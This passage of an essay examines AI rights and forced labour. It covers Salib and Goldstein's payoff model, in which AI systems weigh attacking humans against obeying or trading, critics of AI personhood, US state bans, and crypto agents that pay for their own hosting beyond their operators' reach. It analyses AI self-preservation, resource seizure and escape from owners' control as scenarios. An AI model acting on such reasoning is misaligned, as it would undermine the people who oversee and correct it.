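Suppose the law now protects AI systems from deletion and forced changes to their goals, but lets owners take all of the systems' working time. The first figure in each cell is the AI system's payoff and the second is the humans'.

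| | Humans exploit | Humans leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI system attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI system obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The system does better by obeying than by attacking if humans exploit it, and humans do better by exploiting it if it obeys. In the model's equilibrium, a protected being therefore works for others, much as the second step predicts for a being with Schwitzgebel's sample package of rights. Salib and Goldstein describe a company that is forbidden to delete an old AI model but "starves" it by giving nearly all the company's computers to a newer one.

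The result depends heavily on the numbers, as they point out. If the reward for a one-sided attack falls from 5,000 to 3,999, protection no longer brings peace. The system would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans less than 2,999, and humans could get 3,000 by leaving it alone. The system may also doubt that humans will keep a promise that costs them money.

Salib and Goldstein's solution is trade. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. If each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, after 1,667 exchanges both have more than the 5,000 they could have gained by attacking. The system needs the right to enforce contracts and own what it earns, since otherwise its owner could take the computing time. It also needs the right to sue people who harm it, because an offer from someone who may lawfully destroy it is close to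 a threat.

Their calculation gives an exchange in the distant future the same value as one today. They say that discounting the future would generally just require more exchanges, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange were worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, trading for ever would be worth 3/0.001, or 3,000, and attacking would still be worth more. Very frequent trade would reduce this problem, because little time would pass between exchanges. Even without discounting, mutual attack remains possible if each side expects the other to attack.

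The peace also lasts only while people have something to sell. An AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the job better itself, because people don't use up chips. One short of electricity would have reason to take the power that keeps people alive. Salib and Goldstein admit that their argument fails in that case, and people would then be the ones who need a supporter. To keep the balance of power steady, Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems the rights to reproduce, to improve themselves and to have full privacy.

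Salib and Goldstein also make an economic case. Windfall Trust's summary of it, *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, describes the coming AI economy as one of "unfree or bonded labor" unless the law changes. Unfree workers have little reason to work hard or invent anything, and they can't move to the jobs where they would be most useful. The summary cites an estimate that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18 per cent. But serfdom was profitable for the lords, which helps explain why it lasted.

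The human evidence may not apply to AI systems. Serfs held back effort because they gained nothing from it, but a developer can train a system to work hard for no reward. Salib and Goldstein answer that training is unreliable and that systems with other goals will shirk. It is uncertain how much they would shirk and how much would be gained by paying them. The cost to humans could be large. If AI systems ended up with half of everything, humans would break even only once the economy was twice as big as it would have been without AI rights, which would take about 36 years if rights raised growth from 3 to 5 per cent a year.

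### Objections to giving machines property

Birhane and van Dijk (2020) reject the comparison with slavery altogether. In *Robot Rights?*, they argue that slavery is wrong because it reduces a human being to a machine, and that a robot cannot be wronged this way because it is already a machine. In their view, being human means living in a body among other people, and robots are tools that people use in that life. They add that debates about robot rights draw attention away from the people AI companies exploit.

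If they are right about present systems, a chatbot depends on computing only in the way a fridge depends on electricity, and neither step applies to it. Their argument is weaker against the systems Schwitzgebel has in mind. They doubt that machines will ever have the kind of life they describe, but someone who thinks a being can have interests without a body could accept everything they say about today's robots and still worry about later ones.

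The legal scholar Simon Chesterman agrees that no AI system has yet given evidence of consciousness, but he leaves open whether one will. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), he argues that legislatures could make AI systems legal persons but at present shouldn't. His main practical worry is that companies would use AI personhood to avoid blame. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its maker could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which might own nothing.

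He also doubts proposals to revive the Roman peculium, the fund that a slave managed and his master owned, as a way for AI systems to do business. He notes that legislatures can already create limited-liability structures, and that long-discarded slave law is not the strongest argument for new ones. The peculium also did little to protect the slave, which gives anyone concerned for the AI system another reason to doubt the proposals.

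A company's rights might be little better. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish legal persons that the law creates, such as companies, from those it recognises because of what they are, such as human beings. In most countries, human beings automatically have rights such as freedom from slavery. A company can own a factory and sue its customers, but its shareholders own the company and can take its profits or close it. If Billy had a company's rights and his developer held all the shares, the developer would still control everything he earned.

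*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* mentions, without endorsing it, a different objection: that personhood would let AI systems accumulate resources and concentrate power. Salib and Goldstein accept that a rich system could buy weapons, influence or more computing power. They would make its rights conditional on not using its wealth to become more dangerous, and the Windfall Trust summary proposes taxing large fortunes, whoever owns them. Such rules may be hard to keep once AI systems are rich, because those systems might shape the laws that tax them, as Caribbean planters shaped the laws on labour. Schwitzgebel's ceiling has the advantage of applying before anyone is rich enough to oppose it.

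### Computing instead of food

A person without food dies within weeks, but an AI system that loses access to computing can start again years later exactly where it left off, if someone keeps the file. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested that such a being might need less protection from death and more of a "right to occasional access to hardware".

Storing an AI system as a file costs much less than running it, so its bare survival is less dependent on any one supporter. If the developer has published the model, thousands of people may have copies, and no single owner can end its existence by withdrawing support. But a stored system that never runs does nothing and presumably experiences nothing, so surviving this way may be worth very little to it.

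The possibility of a pause also weakens some threats. "Work or I'll stop running you" is less frightening to a being that doesn't mind waiting. But a hungry worker who refuses an order can still look for another employer or go to court, while a paused system can do neither, and somebody else decides when it runs again. The employer may not even lose a day's work when a system refuses, because he can start an earlier copy that hasn't refused yet.

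The owner may not need threats. The Windfall Trust summary predicts that an owner whose system refuses to work would switch it off and train a more compliant one. The replacement would work willingly, so its work would not be forced labour as defined here. Schwitzgebel mentions the possibility of "happy slaves" who don't want rights, but sets it aside. This possibility is awkward for the second step, since AI systems might do less forced labour than human dependants simply because their owners could change what they wanted.

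### The law in late 2026

Alexander and colleagues report that wherever the law has ruled, AI systems are objects, not holders of rights. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", but the idea did not become law.

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists four American states that have banned AI personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These bans broadly prevent AI systems from holding rights.

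Tennessee is the fourth. According to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), its Senate passed SB 837 by 26 votes to 6 on 6 April, and its House passed it by 93 to 2 two days later. Governor Bill Lee had not yet acted on the bill as of 26 April, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that he signed it that month.

Legislators in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin have introduced bills that would classify AI systems as "non-sentient entities" that can't own property, marry or hold corporate office. Such a law could deny AI systems rights, but it would not be evidence that they feel nothing. None of the three states is among the four that AI Frontiers lists as having enacted bans. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, for example, would exclude AI systems from the legal definition of a person. It has the same sponsor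 and much the same wording as the earlier *HB 1462*.

Some other proposals had little to do with artificial minds. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) traces a Washington State bill to a local vote that gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. The bill's sponsor wanted to stop what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda", and he put AI on the same list as weather and astronomical objects. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri have bills that copy the eleven excluded categories in Utah's law.

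The federal government has also objected to states making their own AI rules. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 calling on states to stop. An executive order can't by itself repeal a state statute.

Even under a ban on AI personhood, an AI might have some secure support. Many American states let people set up trusts for a purpose, such as looking after a grave, without naming anyone who could own the money. A court might accept a trust to keep a particular program running, which would give the program protection similar to a pet's. But the program's owner could still delete it unless the trust also owned the program.

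### Software with a wallet

A program can't legally own a bank account, but it can hold the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, and anyone who has the key can spend the money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand developer Andy Ayrey had set up to post on social media. Ayrey looked after the wallet. The chatbot was in a weaker position than a child whose parents manage her savings, because the law recognises that the child owns the money.

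In Spore.fun, an experiment that began in late 2024, the designers intended software agents to raise money by issuing crypto tokens and to pay for the servers they ran on. The agents ran on sealed hardware, which should stop even the designers from reading the agents' keys.

If people fought over such a fund in court, a judge would have to look for a human or corporate owner, most likely whoever set the agent up or runs it, because the agent can't legally own the money. Suppose an agent earns 5 a day and pays 3 for hosting, leaving it with 200 after 100 days. The agent can spend the 200 without having any legal claim to it, and its operator may legally own the money but have no way to reach it. If the hosting company took the next payment and switched the agent off anyway, the agent could not sue.

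Such an agent would support itself with possessions it doesn't legally own, as many slaves in Georgia partly did, but a secret key rather than witnesses would protect the agent's possessions. This is some evidence that a system that can't legally own property could cover its own costs for a while without a patron. It is not evidence about forced labour, because nobody has shown that these agents would rather do something else. Their designers chose their goals and usually paid for the first server, so if an agent covers its hosting for a year, that may show only that the business makes money, as a vending machine's takings would.
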